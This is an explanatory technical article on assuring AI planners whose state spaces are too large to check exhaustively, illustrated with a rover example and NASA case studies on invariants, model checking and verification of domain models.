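# Assurance for AI planners whose state space is too large to verify

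## What a planner does and how it can go wrong

A planner is an artificial intelligence program that works out in advance which actions will achieve a goal. *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties* (Shrinah and Eder, 2018) lists space missions, search and rescue, and logistics among the uses of planners, and classes such systems as safety-critical because a failure could be catastrophic. *Validation and verification issues in a timeline-based planning system* (Cesta, Finzi and colleagues, 2010) reports that in space applications, even engineers and scientists have difficulty judging models and plans by simple inspection. Checking every case is usually impossible, because a useful planner can meet far more situations than anyone could go through. Confidence in a planner must therefore rest on other evidence, and what that evidence must show depends on how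 planners work and how they fail.

### States, actions and plans

A state is a complete description of the modelled situation at one moment. An action has preconditions, which must hold before it can take place, and effects, which are the changes it makes. Nau (2025), in *Deterministic Representation and Acting*, a set of lecture slides for a planning textbook, writes this model as a triple (S, A, γ), where S is a finite set of states, A is a finite set of actions, and γ is a function that takes a state and an action to the next state. If the preconditions of action a do not hold in state s, then a is not applicable in s and γ(s, a) is undefined.

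Engineers can write γ out as a table only for very small problems. For larger ones, they write a domain model, which describes the available actions, what each requires and what each changes. The planner computes states from this model as it searches. The state space consists of all the states the model allows and the actions that lead from one to another.

A planning problem consists of a domain model, a starting state s₀ and a goal. A plan is a sequence of actions ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩. It solves the problem if each action is applicable in the state it is applied to, so that s₁ = γ(s₀, a₁), s₂ = γ(s₁, a₂) and so on, and if the last state satisfies the goal. Many planners read problems written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the de facto standard. PDDL separates the domain model from the starting state and goal, so one model can be used for many problems.

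Take a rover that can stand at any of 10 sites, with 100 possible battery levels and 20 yes/no facts. Two of the facts are "brake on" and "arm deployed"; the others record such things as which sites the rover has already sampled. That gives 10 × 100 × 2²⁰ combinations, a little over a billion states, from a model that fits on half a page:

| Action | Requires | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| Set brake | nothing | brake on |
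| Release brake | arm stowed | brake off |
| Deploy arm | brake on | arm deployed |
| Stow arm | nothing | arm stowed |
| Drive to another site | brake off, enough battery for the distance | new site, lower battery |
| Sample | arm deployed | current site sampled |
| Recharge | nothing | battery full |

The engineers' one requirement is that the rover must never drive with the arm deployed. A requirement states, independently of the domain model, what must always or never happen, whereas a goal concerns only the final state. This requirement does not appear in the table, and the definition of the drive action does not include the arm. If the requirement holds, it is because of the conditions on the brake and the arm.

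Suppose the rover is at site 1 with the brake on, the arm stowed and the battery at level 80. The goal is a sample from site 4, and the drive there uses 30 levels. A correct plan has five actions: release brake, drive to site 4, set brake, deploy arm, sample. The rover can release the brake because the arm is stowed, drive because the brake is off and the battery is sufficient, and deploy the arm because the brake is on again. The plan ends with the battery at 50 and site 4 sampled. The arm is stowed during the only drive, so the plan meets the requirement as well as the goal.

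This is classical planning, the simplest kind, in which one actor takes one action at a time, each action has a single certain outcome, and the current state is fully known. Spacecraft usually need more. MrSPOCK, the planner that Cesta and colleagues worked on, draws up three-month plans for the European Space Agency's Mars Express orbiter. It assigns activities to stretches of time, under constraints such as four hours of uplink in every 24 and science only around the point of the orbit closest to Mars. The result is a schedule rather than a simple sequence of actions, but an engineer still has to check whether it obeys the model and whether it is safe to carry out.

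### An incorrect plan, or no plan in time

*Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000) describes two ways a planner can fail. It can return an incorrect plan, or it can fail to return any plan within its time limit, which is called non-convergence. The paper counts a plan as correct if it commands the spacecraft, Deep Space 1, in a way that is consistent with the accepted requirements. The planner was part of the Remote Agent, the first artificially intelligent agent to control a NASA spacecraft, and no human had the chance to intervene between planning and execution.

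A plan can solve its planning problem and still be incorrect by that standard. If "arm stowed" is removed from the release-brake line of the rover's model, the planner can return four actions for the same problem: deploy arm, release brake, drive to site 4, sample. Every action is applicable and the last state satisfies the goal, but the rover drives with its arm out. The unsafe plan is also one action shorter than the safe one, so a planner that looks for the shortest plan would return it.

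A planner can fail to converge even when there is no error anywhere. The search space grows exponentially, so, as Smith and colleagues note, there will always be inputs for which a plan exists but the planner cannot find it in time. According to Nau, deciding whether a planning problem has a solution is EXPSPACE-complete when the problem is given compactly as state variables and action descriptions. It is therefore among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory exponential in the length of the input. For a fixed domain known in advance, the bound is lower (PSPACE, memory polynomial in the length of the input), and typical cases are often far easier than the worst ones.

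The harm from a missing plan depends on what the machine can do in the meantime. On Deep Space 1, the executive, the component that carries out plans, put the spacecraft into an idle state in which it could remain indefinitely without harm before requesting a plan. It typically allowed between one and four hours for planning. A rover can wait in the same way if it is parked with its brake on and its battery full, but not if it is losing charge at dusk.

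Errors in the domain model can produce either failure. According to Shrinah and Eder, such errors can lead the planner to find no plan, to generate an unrealistic plan that will fail in the real world, or to generate an unsafe one. Suppose an engineer wrote by mistake that sampling requires the brake off as well as the arm out. The rover could then never sample, because the arm comes out only with the brake on, and the brake comes off only with the arm in. Someone timing the planner could mistake this error for a slow search.

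Making a planner less likely to return an incorrect plan can make it more likely to return no plan in time. Each precondition that engineers add for safety removes some plans from the search, and for some problems it may remove the last one. Evidence that the plans are correct is not enough, because a planner that never returned a plan would also never return an incorrect one. Separate evidence is needed that the planner will produce plans in time.

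### From requirement to execution

Smith and colleagues also set out what makes a planner's output correct. The requirements must themselves be right and complete. The domain model must entail them, which means that every plan the model allows satisfies them. And the planner must enforce the model, returning only plans that are correct under it; such a planner is called sound. If these conditions hold, so does the conclusion about the plans. In terms of sets:

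plans the planner returns ⊆ plans the model allows ⊆ plans that satisfy the requirements

This simple argument helps to locate an error. With the missing precondition on the brake, the requirement was right and the planner was sound, but the model no longer entailed the requirement. A mistake in the planner's own battery arithmetic would break the inclusion on the left, and work on the domain model would not reveal it. Soundness cannot be taken for granted in practice, because *Proof-Carrying Plans* (2020) noted that no mainstream planner had yet been fully verified. Both inclusions could also hold while the requirements were incomplete, for example if nobody had written down that the rover must not drive with its drill in the ground.

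The chain also explains why the requirement has to come from outside the model. Smith and colleagues argue that there is little point in validating the model against itself. A checker that worked only from the faulty rover model would approve the four-action plan, since that model permits every step. The researchers' remedy was to write a small second specification in formal logic and have spacecraft experts review an English translation of it. They did not regard this as foolproof, because the requirements might be incomplete and the translations might be wrong.

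A correct plan is still a prediction. When it is executed, the machine and its surroundings have to behave closely enough to the model for the requirement to hold. Cesta and colleagues warn that an inaccurate model can yield plans that are correct for the model but useless in the real world. They add that even a valid plan can be brittle, because nobody can model every disturbance in advance. Nau gives examples for a service robot: its gripper slips on a doorknob, a navigation error takes it to the wrong room, or someone puts an unexpected object on it.

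Suppose the rover's arm jams halfway while its motor reports that it is stowed. The next planning problem starts from a state with the arm stowed, and the planner returns a correct plan that releases the brake and drives. The rover then drives with its arm out, even though the requirement, the model's rules and the planner are all correct. Nau regards errors of prediction as usually tolerable if they are infrequent and have no severe consequences. That covers a rover that arrives with less charge than predicted and can plan again, but not one that breaks its arm against a rock.

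Engineers divide the work on these links into verification and validation. Verification shows that a thing meets its written specification, and validation shows that the specification or model fits the real need and the real world. Checking whether the rover's model entails the rule about the arm is verification, as is checking whether the planner's output conforms to the model. Checking whether the rule is the right one, and whether the drive to site 4 really uses 30 battery levels, is validation, which requires measurements and people who know the machine. The literature uses these terms inconsistently. Cesta and colleagues use "domain validation" for showing that a model allows no plan that violates a given property, while Shrinah and Eder call the same task "domain model verification".

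### What a claim about a planner can cover

Assurance is justified confidence in a stated claim, with its assumptions and evidence set out. The emphasis on the claim comes from systems engineering. In ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2019), an international standard on the vocabulary of assurance, the essential concept is stating claims and supporting them with argument and evidence. The current edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), does not specify how to measure or demonstrate any particular property. For planners, this is most of the difficulty. It starts with wording the claim, because "the planner is safe" can mean at least three different things.

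An assurance claim can cover every plan the planner could return, for example that no plan will have the rover drive with its arm deployed. A single counterexample refutes it. Smith and colleagues describe the ideal as a proof that the model will always, or never, generate plans in which particular conditions hold. They thought this possible for some requirements but "almost certainly undecidable in general", meaning that no procedure could settle every case.

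A claim about every plan must also specify the starting states it covers, and perhaps the goals. If the rover starts with the brake off and the arm already out, its first action can be to drive, and the requirement fails even though every line of the model is as the engineers intended. Shrinah and Eder point out that the methods available in 2018 all needed a specific initial state and a model covering a finite set of problems, so none verified a domain model in its full generality.

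A much smaller claim is that the plan the planner has just returned is correct. To verify the rover's plan, a person or program steps through the five actions, computes each state and checks the arm whenever the rover drives. The Deep Space 1 testers used a test oracle, a program that decided whether an individual plan satisfied the requirements. Cesta and colleagues observe that verifying plans is much easier than showing that the planner itself is correct. However, verifying one plan does not show that the next will be correct, and there is nothing to verify when the planner returns no plan.

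The remaining claim is about how often plans fail. Smith and colleagues concluded from their test results that the Remote Agent planner would find no plan at only 0.5% of all possible start times. That figure is for one baseline set of goals and counts all possible start times, so the planner would fail more often in use if actual requests clustered around the difficult times. Anyone giving a failure rate for the rover would likewise have to specify which sites, battery levels and goals it covers, and whether it counts incorrect plans, missing plans or failures during execution.

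For non-convergence, engineers can often do no more than estimate how frequently it happens. They can't guarantee convergence on every solvable problem if some plans will always take too long to find, and checking a single plan comes too late to help. Smith and colleagues therefore aimed to show through testing that the planner converges on all of the most likely inputs and a high proportion of the rest. For incorrect plans, engineers have more options and should choose among them based on the severity of the harm. A low rate of incorrect plans may be acceptable if they waste an afternoon of the rover's time, but if one bad plan can break the arm, engineers have reason to want a proof about every plan or a check on each plan before the rover moves.

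## What can be proved without visiting every state

A proof that no plan will ever have the rover drive with its arm deployed must cover every state the rover can reach. A computer can visit all of them when the model is as small as the rover's. Adding a modest amount of detail creates too many states to visit, and engineers then need methods that draw conclusions about many states at once.

### How fast the states multiply

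A program that visits a million states a second would get through the rover's 1,048,576,000 states in under 18 minutes. Each yes/no fact added to the present 20 doubles the number of states. Twenty more, such as a power switch and a fault flag for each of ten instruments, would bring the total to about 1.1 × 10¹⁵, and the same program would take about 35 years.

Memory runs out as well. The standard tool is a model checker, which starts from the initial states, applies every possible action and searches for a violation of the requirement. Pecheur, in *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA*, explains that it has to store the states it has explored to avoid going round in loops. Even at one bit per state, this record takes 131 megabytes for the small rover and 137 terabytes for the one with 40 facts.

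Engineers call this growth state explosion. When Pecheur wrote, soon after the Remote Agent's flight in 1999, the best tools could handle several million states. Hardware is much faster now, but a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only ten more yes/no facts in the same time.

### What the complexity results imply

Complexity theory gives strong reasons to doubt that any search can avoid the explosion on every model. Its results on planning apply directly, because checking a requirement is itself a planning problem. The rover can break its rule exactly when there is a plan for the goal "arm deployed, brake off and enough charge to drive".

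*The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) proves that deciding whether a plan exists in classical planning is PSPACE-complete when every fact is a yes/no condition and the input lists every action separately. This means that the problem can be solved with polynomial memory, and that no other problem solvable with polynomial memory is harder. The higher class that Nau gives, EXPSPACE, applies to more compact descriptions, where one line such as "drive to another site" can stand for many actions.

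With n conditions there are 2ⁿ states, so a plan of 2ⁿ or more actions must pass through some state twice. Cutting out the loop leaves a shorter plan, which means any solvable problem has a solution of fewer than 2ⁿ actions. To look for one, a program can pick a state as the midpoint, search separately for the first and second halves, and split each half again in the same way. For the rover's billion states, 30 rounds of halving reduce the plan to single actions, so the program never holds more than about 30 midpoints in memory. But it may have to try a billion candidates for each midpoint, which would take far too long.

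Bylander showed that the problem is also as hard as any in its class by translating computations with limited memory into planning problems, using three actions for each kind of step. A fast method for all planning problems would therefore give a fast method for every other problem in PSPACE, which most computer scientists think is impossible, although nobody has proved it. The result holds even if every action has at most two preconditions and two effects, a limit that every row of the rover's table meets. It also holds for every kind of planner.

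When numbers have no upper limit, planning is undecidable in general, so no program can correctly determine for every model whether a plan exists. Helal and Lakemeyer (2025), in *Simple Numeric Planning with Two Variables is Decidable*, trace this result to Helmert (2002). His proof needs only actions that add constants to numbers and compare numbers with zero. Such actions can imitate an abacus program, a simple program that counts up and down in a few registers, while the model's yes/no facts record which line of the program comes next. Two registers are enough to imitate any computer, so a procedure that always decided whether a plan exists would also decide whether any given program ever stops, which Turing proved impossible.

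Researchers have since located the boundary of decidability quite precisely. Helal and Lakemeyer proved that planning with two numeric variables is decidable, but adding a single yes/no fact makes it undecidable. Forbidding conditions that combine several variables does not restore decidability, according to *Structurally Restricted Fragments of Numeric Planning*.

These results are all about whole classes of models. PSPACE-completeness means that the class contains very hard models, but the rover's may not be one of them. Bylander suggested looking at average running time instead of the worst case, and cited an analysis in which most planning problems have efficient solutions, under certain assumptions about how the problems are distributed. Undecidability means that no single program works for all models, though a property of a particular model may still be provable. If the engineers gave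 the rover an odometer that counts kilometres without limit, its state space would become infinite, but proving that it never drives with its arm out would still take seven short checks.

### An invariant for the rover

Those checks establish an invariant, which is a property that holds in every state reachable from the start. The method is induction. An engineer shows that the property holds at the start, and then that no action can lead from a state in which it holds to a state in which it does not. A property that passes both tests is an inductive invariant. For the rover, a suitable one is:

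*If the arm is deployed, the brake is on.*

At the start the arm is stowed, so the property holds. Now suppose that it holds in some state, and that the rover takes one of its seven actions:

| Action | Why the property still holds afterwards |
|---|---|
| Set brake | The brake is now on |
| Release brake | The action requires a stowed arm and does not move it |
| Deploy arm | The action requires the brake on and does not release it |
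| Stow arm | The arm is now stowed |
| Drive to another site | Neither the arm nor the brake changes |
| Sample | Neither the arm nor the brake changes |
| Recharge | Neither the arm nor the brake changes |

The property therefore holds in every reachable state. The rover can drive only with the brake off, and the arm can't be deployed while the brake is off, so the rover never drives with its arm out. This is true of every plan the model allows, whatever its length or goal.

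The proof works for any starting state that satisfies the property, which includes 786 million of the rover's states. In the other 262 million, the arm is out and the brake is off. An argument of this form therefore avoids Shrinah and Eder's complaint that the methods of 2018 each needed a specific initial state. The work depends on the number of actions in the model and hardly at all on the number of states. Twenty more yes/no facts would add no rows to the table unless they came with new actions, and a new action that affected neither the arm nor the brake would add one trivial row.

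When the model contains an error, the table shows where it is. If the release-brake action does not require "arm stowed", the second row fails because the rover can release the brake while the arm is deployed. This omission allowed the unsafe four-action plan, and the engineers would have found it from the table without running the planner.

Programs called theorem provers can carry out such inductions and check every step. According to Pecheur, they can prove properties of a design in full generality, but they require so much effort and skill that only verification experts can use them, and only on small designs. Much of this effort goes into finding a property that can be proved by induction.

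### Finding the invariant automatically

A requirement can be true in every reachable state and still not be provable by induction. One example is the rover's requirement that "whenever the rover is able to drive, its arm is stowed". Suppose the arm is deployed, the brake is off and the battery is flat. The requirement holds because the rover cannot drive, but once the battery recharges, the rover can drive with its arm out. No plan reaches that state from a proper start, but the induction covers every state in which the requirement holds, reachable or not. The engineer therefore has to find a stronger property that excludes the state. Here it is enough to require that the arm is stowed whenever the brake is off, regardless of the battery's charge.

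A program can find invariants of a simple form, even when the model has hundreds of facts and a person may not understand it well enough to find them by hand. The program lists every statement of that form that is true at the start. It then discards each statement that some action could make false, assuming that the statements still on the list held before the action. It repeats this until a whole pass removes nothing. The remaining statements are invariants, and together they form an inductive invariant.

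Take the brake and the arm, and statements that mention at most two facts. Five are true at the start:

- the brake is on
- the arm is stowed
- the brake is on or the arm is deployed
- the brake is off or the arm is stowed
- the brake is on or the arm is stowed

Releasing the brake can falsify "the brake is on" and "the brake is on or the arm is deployed". Deploying the arm can falsify "the arm is stowed" and "the brake is off or the arm is stowed". Only "the brake is on or the arm is stowed" remains, and it is logically equivalent to the invariant in the proof above. The program finds it without using the requirement.

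The procedure takes little computation because the number of candidates grows slowly. The rover's 20 yes/no facts give 800 statements with one or two facts. Doubling the number of facts to 40 gives 3,200 statements, four times as many, while the state space becomes a million times as large. Several planners run a procedure like this before they search, because knowing that two facts can never hold together lets them discard part of the search.

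The program can find only invariants that fit the form it starts with. It would miss an invariant that needs three facts at once, unless someone widened the form, which would add 9,120 candidates. It would also miss one that relates the battery level to the distance from a charging point, because that takes arithmetic. With unbounded numbers, no procedure can prove every true property, because that would contradict Helmert's result. The objection therefore applies strongly to requirements about charge, time and distance, and much less to interlocks like the one between the brake and the arm. If the search finds no suitable invariant, the requirement remains undecided and the engineers have to try another method.

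### Sets of states and smaller models

Symbolic model checking reaches the same kind of conclusion by exploration. The program handles sets of states rather than single states, and represents each set by a condition that its members satisfy. Suppose it starts with all states in which the brake is on and the arm is stowed, whatever the site, the battery level and the other facts. The condition for these 262 million states has two terms. After one action, the rover may also have released the brake or deployed the arm, so the set grows to "brake on or arm stowed", which covers 786 million states. A second round of actions adds no states, so the program has found every reachable state, and none of them has the arm deployed with the brake off.

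Pecheur explains that programs usually store such conditions as binary decision diagrams, which are compact and very efficient to manipulate. A binary decision diagram works like a flow chart of yes/no questions in which identical branches are merged. The rover's set needs only two questions: whether the brake is on and, if not, whether the arm is stowed. Some sets have no short description, and in the worst case the diagrams still grow exponentially with the size of the system. A requirement linking the battery level to all the sites already visited would be a much harder case than the arm and the brake.

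*Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (2021) describes nuXmv, a symbolic model checker that can also handle infinite state spaces because it accepts integers and real numbers. The researchers wrote a software agent in Soar, a rule-based system for building such agents, for a conceptual case study of urban air mobility. They then translated the agent into a nuXmv model to prove that it satisfied its requirements.

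Another approach is to shrink the model before checking it. An engineer removes some facts, along with every precondition that mentions them. Any sequence of actions that is possible in the full model is still possible in the smaller one, which usually permits others as well. Such an abstraction is said to over-approximate the behaviour. If no sequence violates the requirement in the smaller model, none does in the full model.

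A counterexample in a reduced model may not hold in the full model. Suppose the engineer keeps only the arm, which leaves two states. Driving then has no preconditions, so the rover can deploy its arm and drive. In the full model this sequence is impossible, because the brake is still on when the rover tries to drive. With the brake put back, the reduced model has four states. The rover can reach three of them and cannot drive with its arm out in any of those, which proves the requirement for the full model's billion states.

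Programs can run this cycle automatically. They replay each counterexample on the detailed model and, if it cannot occur there, add the detail that rules it out. *Platform-Aware Mission Planning* (2025) combines a planner and a verification engine in a similar loop. The planner works on a high-level model that ignores details of the machine. It needs to find only one plan that achieves the mission's goals, but that plan must be safe in every possible execution, including the variations that the high-level model leaves out.

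An engineer who makes a model smaller by deleting an action gets a model that permits less than the full one. Any counterexample found in the smaller model is genuine, but finding none proves nothing about the full model. Pecheur considered the hardest part of model checking to be turning software into a model that was both faithful and small enough to check, because this took a deep understanding of the software and the tool. Some of that work is unnecessary for a planner, because its domain model is already a description of states and actions rather than program code.

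### Proofs up to a fixed number of actions

Bounded model checking keeps the detail and limits the length of the plans. The program makes a separate copy of the model's variables for each moment from 0 to k and joins them in one formula:

Start(s₀) ∧ Step(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Step(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (Bad(s₀) ∨ … ∨ Bad(sₖ))

Here Start is true of the permitted starting states, Step is true of two states if some action leads from the first to the second, and Bad is true of a state that violates the requirement. A program called a SAT solver then searches for values that make the formula true. If it finds them, they describe a sequence of at most k actions that ends in a violation. If it proves that there are none, no violation is possible within k actions.

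The formula stays small. One state of the rover takes 31 yes/no variables: 4 for the site, 7 for the battery level and 20 for the facts. Fifty actions need 51 copies of these variables, or 1,581 in total, plus a few to record which action was chosen. Adding 20 facts raises the 1,581 to 2,601. The solver's running time can still grow exponentially, but it doesn't on many practical formulas.

A bounded check misses any violation that takes more than k actions to reach. In the faulty rover model, reaching a state with the arm out and the brake off takes two actions, deploying the arm and releasing the brake, so a check with k = 1 would have found nothing wrong. The count behind Bylander's theorem gives a safe value for k. The shortest route to any state never visits the same state twice, so any reachable violation can be reached in at most one action fewer than the number of states. For n yes/no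 conditions, this is 2ⁿ − 1 actions, and a bounded check of that length is a complete proof.

For the full rover, the limit is 1,048,575,999 actions, and the formula would have more than 32 billion variables. A much lower limit is usually enough, because few models have states that take so many actions to reach, but working out the true figure can be as hard as the original problem. Special structure can lower the limit. Bylander showed that if no action ever makes a condition false, the shortest plan has no more actions than there are conditions. With 40 conditions, that means at most 40 actions instead of about a trillion. Abstraction can also lower the limit. In the four-state model of the brake and the arm, a check of three actions is complete, and its result carries over to the full rover.

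Engineers also apply the technique to program code. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) reports its use on a drone's collision-avoidance software, in a project that followed the aviation industry's standard for airborne software. The developers left the inputs open so that the tool, ESBMC, could consider every possible value. Ordinary tests had exercised fewer statements and branches than expected in several files. With open inputs, the result does not depend on the choice of test data, but it covers only the properties the developers wrote down and the code they gave to the tool.

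### Every environment within stated bounds

Leaving the inputs open also works for a machine's surroundings. In *Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, Ain, Kole and colleagues applied the idea to missions flown by a single drone. Developers normally test such missions in simulation on a finite number of maps, and a mission that is safe on all of them may still fail on an untested one. The researchers wanted to know whether a fixed mission policy meets its requirements on every map within explicit limits.

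Their model describes a mission as a series of discrete steps through a bounded three-dimensional space. The drone begins in an initial state, passes through navigation states and finishes in a landing state. Its battery drains as it flies, and it must stay within altitude limits and avoid obstacles and no-fly zones. An emergency state represents failure, which the researchers define as having no safe way left to recover. The positions of the obstacles and zones are unknowns in the formula, but their numbers have fixed limits.

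A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which extends a SAT solver with theories such as arithmetic, then searches for a map and a flight that together violate the requirements. If it finds such a pair, the developers get the map and the trajectory that fails on it. If it proves that no such pair exists, the policy is correct for every map within the bounds. Ain and colleagues point out that ordinary bounded model checking would establish this for one fixed system at a time.

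The rover example shows how proof differs from testing. Ten sites have 45 direct routes between them, and if rocks may block any of these, there are 2⁴⁵ possible maps, or about 35 trillion. Testing could cover only a tiny fraction of them. An SMT formula represents the routes as 45 additional unknowns, and one proof that the formula has no solution covers all the maps.

That proof would hold only if the machine follows the policy that was verified and movement in discrete steps matches continuous flight or driving closely enough. A collision halfway between two steps, for instance, may not appear in the model. The proof depends just as much on the limits set on the environment. Wider limits make the guarantee more useful but give the solver more to search, so developers may have to settle for the widest limits at which it still finishes. If the drone then meets more obstacles than the formula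 allowed for, the proof no longer covers its flight, and its operators need a way to notice this while it is in the air.

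## Formal checks of the domain model

The domain model is the natural place to begin a formal check. *Workshop on Verification and Validation of Model-Based Planning and Scheduling Systems* (Fox, Goldberg and colleagues, 2005) reports that the planning engine stays largely the same from one application to the next, and that experience shows most errors are in the models. Pecheur says that someone writing a domain model should be able to rely on the engine as a C programmer relies on a C compiler, and look for mistakes in the model.

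### Translating the rover's model

A model checker needs a set of variables, their starting values and rules for changing them. A domain model has almost the same form, so most of the translation is mechanical. Each action becomes a rule with a condition and an update. Two of the rover's rules are:

- release brake: if arm = stowed, then brake := off
- drive from i to j: if site = i, brake = off and battery ≥ d(i, j), then site := j and battery := battery − d(i, j)

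Here d(i, j) is the number of battery levels the drive uses. The starting values come from the planning problem. At each step the checker may apply any rule whose condition holds, so its runs include every plan the model allows from those starting values.

The requirement becomes a formula in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G p means that p holds at every step of a run, and F p means that p holds at some step. The rover must never drive with its arm deployed:

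G ¬(arm = deployed ∧ last action = drive)

The translator adds "last action" as an extra variable. The checker then looks for a counterexample, which is a run that makes the formula false. The correct model has none. If an engineer leaves "requires arm stowed" out of the release-brake action, the checker finds this one:

| Action | Brake | Arm | Site | Battery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | on | stowed | 1 | 80 |
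| Deploy arm | on | deployed | 1 | 80 |
| Release brake | off | deployed | 1 | 80 |
| Drive to site 4 | off | deployed | 4 | 50 |

The engineer can replay the run and see that the brake should not have come off. The counterexample does not determine the repair. Either restoring the missing precondition or adding "arm stowed" as a precondition of the drive action would remove the counterexample, but the second repair would still let the rover stand with its arm out and its brake off.

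Pecheur points out that a developer who does not know the checker's language also needs the requirement translated into it and the counterexample translated back. NASA developers used such a translator on a model of a plant for making spacecraft propellant on Mars. The model was written for Livingstone, the Remote Agent's diagnosis component, and the developers could write their requirements in Livingstone's notation. The model's state space was huge, but every state lay within three steps of the start, and a symbolic model checker processed it in under a minute. Pecheur expects most such models to have broad, shallow state spaces, because they describe what is possible and put few constraints on the order of events.

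### What the NASA studies found

Penix, Pecheur and Havelund tried the approach on planner models in 1998. They took a small model of an autonomous robot, written for the Remote Agent's planner, and translated it by hand for three model checkers. Pecheur reports that the analysis found several flaws that testing had missed. He does not describe them, so his account doesn't show how much harm they would have done. SMV, a symbolic checker, took 0.05 seconds, while Spin and Murphi, which go through states one at a time, took about 30 seconds.

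The translation ignored all timing, which matters a great deal in spacecraft plans. In *Verification of plan models using UPPAAL*, Khatib, Muscettola and Havelund kept the timing by using UPPAAL, a checker for timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. In their example, a rover waits at its spacecraft for up to 10 time units, takes 5 to 20 to reach a rock and 3 to 9 to pick it up. They modeled the rover and the rock as separate automata and each duration as a condition on a clock. When they checked whether the rover could ever have the rock, UPPAAL returned a run that matched the planner's plan, in which the rover has the rock after 8 to 39 units.

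The algorithm worked well only for models of limited size and complexity. Khatib and colleagues considered complete planning models much too complex to translate.

In *Automated Testing of Planning Models* (2008), Havelund, Groce and colleagues worked on a mission-sized model from ASPEN, the planner on board NASA's Earth Observer 1 satellite. ASPEN scheduled follow-up images when the satellite detected a flood or a fire. Testers had been running the planner on various goals and inspecting about 100 plans by hand. The researchers instead built a tool that translates ASPEN's models into Promela, the input language of the Spin model checker.

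The tool's demonstration used a small model of a rover that can drill, recharge and send its results to a spacecraft. Spin checked the claim that no run ever completes a transmission, so any counterexample would be a plan for one. It returned a run in which the rover transmitted before it had drilled anything, because the transmit action lacked the precondition that the data buffer must be full.

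After that repair, Spin found no run at all. Drilling uses 70 units of power and transmitting uses 30. A starting charge of 75 and a recharge of 25 cover exactly that, but the model also requires the charge to stay at or above 10. The researchers raised the starting charge and the battery's capacity by 10 units each, and Spin then produced a sensible plan. On a real rover, this change would be legitimate only if the battery held the extra charge. ASPEN could not have shown that no plan existed, because it searches only part of the space. With a complete search by a model checker, researchers can tell an error in the model from a slow planner.

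The satellite's model had well over 100 activities and about 7,300 lines, which became about 4,000 lines of Promela. Two imaging instruments shared a data recorder, and the designers were worried that reading and writing could overlap, which must never happen. Spin searched 10 million states in 11.6 minutes on one processor, then 2.5 billion states in 2.6 days (8 hours on eight processors), and found no overlap.

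Neither search was complete. To save memory, Spin used bit-state hashing, which marks each visited state with a few bits in a table instead of storing the state itself. If two states share the same bits, Spin treats the later one as already visited and skips it, along with any states reachable only through it. Any violation Spin finds can occur in the translated model, but finding none does not rule out violations in the skipped states.

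Havelund and colleagues claimed to have verified the absence of unsafe plans "with high probability". They gave no figure for that probability, and it can't be calculated from the number of states searched unless the total is known. The satellite's model was far more detailed than the rover's, which already has a billion states. The search still covered much more than reading 100 plans.

The translation also omitted features including durations, real numbers and priorities, and users had to rewrite the model's C++ functions by hand. Dropping a time limit or any other precondition does not invalidate a finding of no violations, but dropping an effect can hide a violation. For example, an activity in the translated model could not change the value of a parameter passed to it by another activity, so the check would have missed any violation that depended on such a change.

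### Counterexamples that no planner would return

Havelund and colleagues warned that planning models contain many runs that achieve no meaningful goal, so a requirement stated for all runs has to be limited to the runs that achieve one. Shrinah and Eder turned this concern into a general objection. A checker that ignores the goal can return a run that breaks the requirement without reaching the goal, and a sound planner would never return that run as a plan. They feared that designers would add preconditions to block such runs and so block plans the mission needs, or that real errors would go unnoticed among the false ones.

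*Model Checking Artificial Intelligence Based Planners* (Smith, Holzmann and colleagues, 2005) gives the example of a spacecraft that must schedule five data-producing activities with a buffer that holds four blocks of data. Two other activities empty the buffer. The researchers used the model checker Spin to check that every plan schedules all five data-producing activities. Spin found a plan that scheduled both emptying activities at the start, when the buffer had nothing in it. Four data-producing activities then filled the buffer and left no room for the fifth.

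Shrinah and Eder are right that this run is not a plan. But the requirement is the same as the goal, so a check restricted to runs that achieve the goal could never fail. The run does show a dead end that the planner may have to backtrack from, which could affect whether it finds a plan in time.

One remedy is to include the goal in the check. A counterexample then counts as valid if it breaks the requirement, achieves the goal from the given start, and is not redundant, meaning that no shorter subsequence of its actions also achieves the goal.

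To find valid counterexamples with a model checker, they replace the requirement p by a formula that also mentions the goal g:

¬(F ¬p ∧ F g)

They also add "the goal has not yet been achieved" to the condition of every rule, so each run stops when it reaches the goal. A counterexample to the new formula must break the requirement on its way to the goal. If there is none, every run satisfies F g ⇒ G p, meaning that any run that reaches the goal meets the requirement at every step. A planner can also search for counterexamples. Shrinah and Eder added "break the requirement at some point" to the planning problem and ran the planner MIPS-XXL with breadth-first search. Any plan it returns is a counterexample, and if a complete search finds no plan, no counterexample exists.

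They illustrated the method with Cave Diving, a problem from a planning competition. A diver can carry four oxygen tanks and uses one for each swim between locations and one for each photograph. The diver can surface only at the entrance. The requirement is that the diver never drowns, which means never being at an underwater location away from the entrance with no full tank to hand. The goal is to photograph location L1 and return to the surface. Shrinah and Eder ran four checks:

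| What the check included | Counterexample | Why they rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement only | Prepare one tank, enter, swim to L1 | It achieves no goal |
| Requirement and photograph | Prepare two tanks, enter, swim to L1, take the photograph | The diver does not return |
| Requirement and full goal, but runs continue after the goal | Prepare four tanks, complete the dive, enter again, swim to L1 | The planner would have stopped after the dive |
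| Requirement and full goal, and runs stop at the goal | None | |

For the faulty rover with the goal of a sample from site 4, the method extends the earlier counterexample by one action. The resulting plan is deploy arm, release brake, drive, sample. The planner itself could return this unsafe plan, so adding the goal does not change the verdict.

Shrinah and Eder also measured how much computation the method needs by counting the states that each tool examined. They used artificial models with 2²⁰ states, a thousandth of the rover's number. When an error lay on the way to the goal, Spin examined more states with the goal than without it, because it had to continue from the error to the goal. In a model without errors, Spin examined fewer states with the goal, because runs stopped early. MIPS-XXL examined more states even in a model without errors once the goal was more than three steps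 away, because tracking the requirement made its model larger. The researchers chose models that fit in 10 gigabytes of memory, so the experiments show that the method is feasible but not how much computation it would need for a mission-sized model.

### One goal at a time

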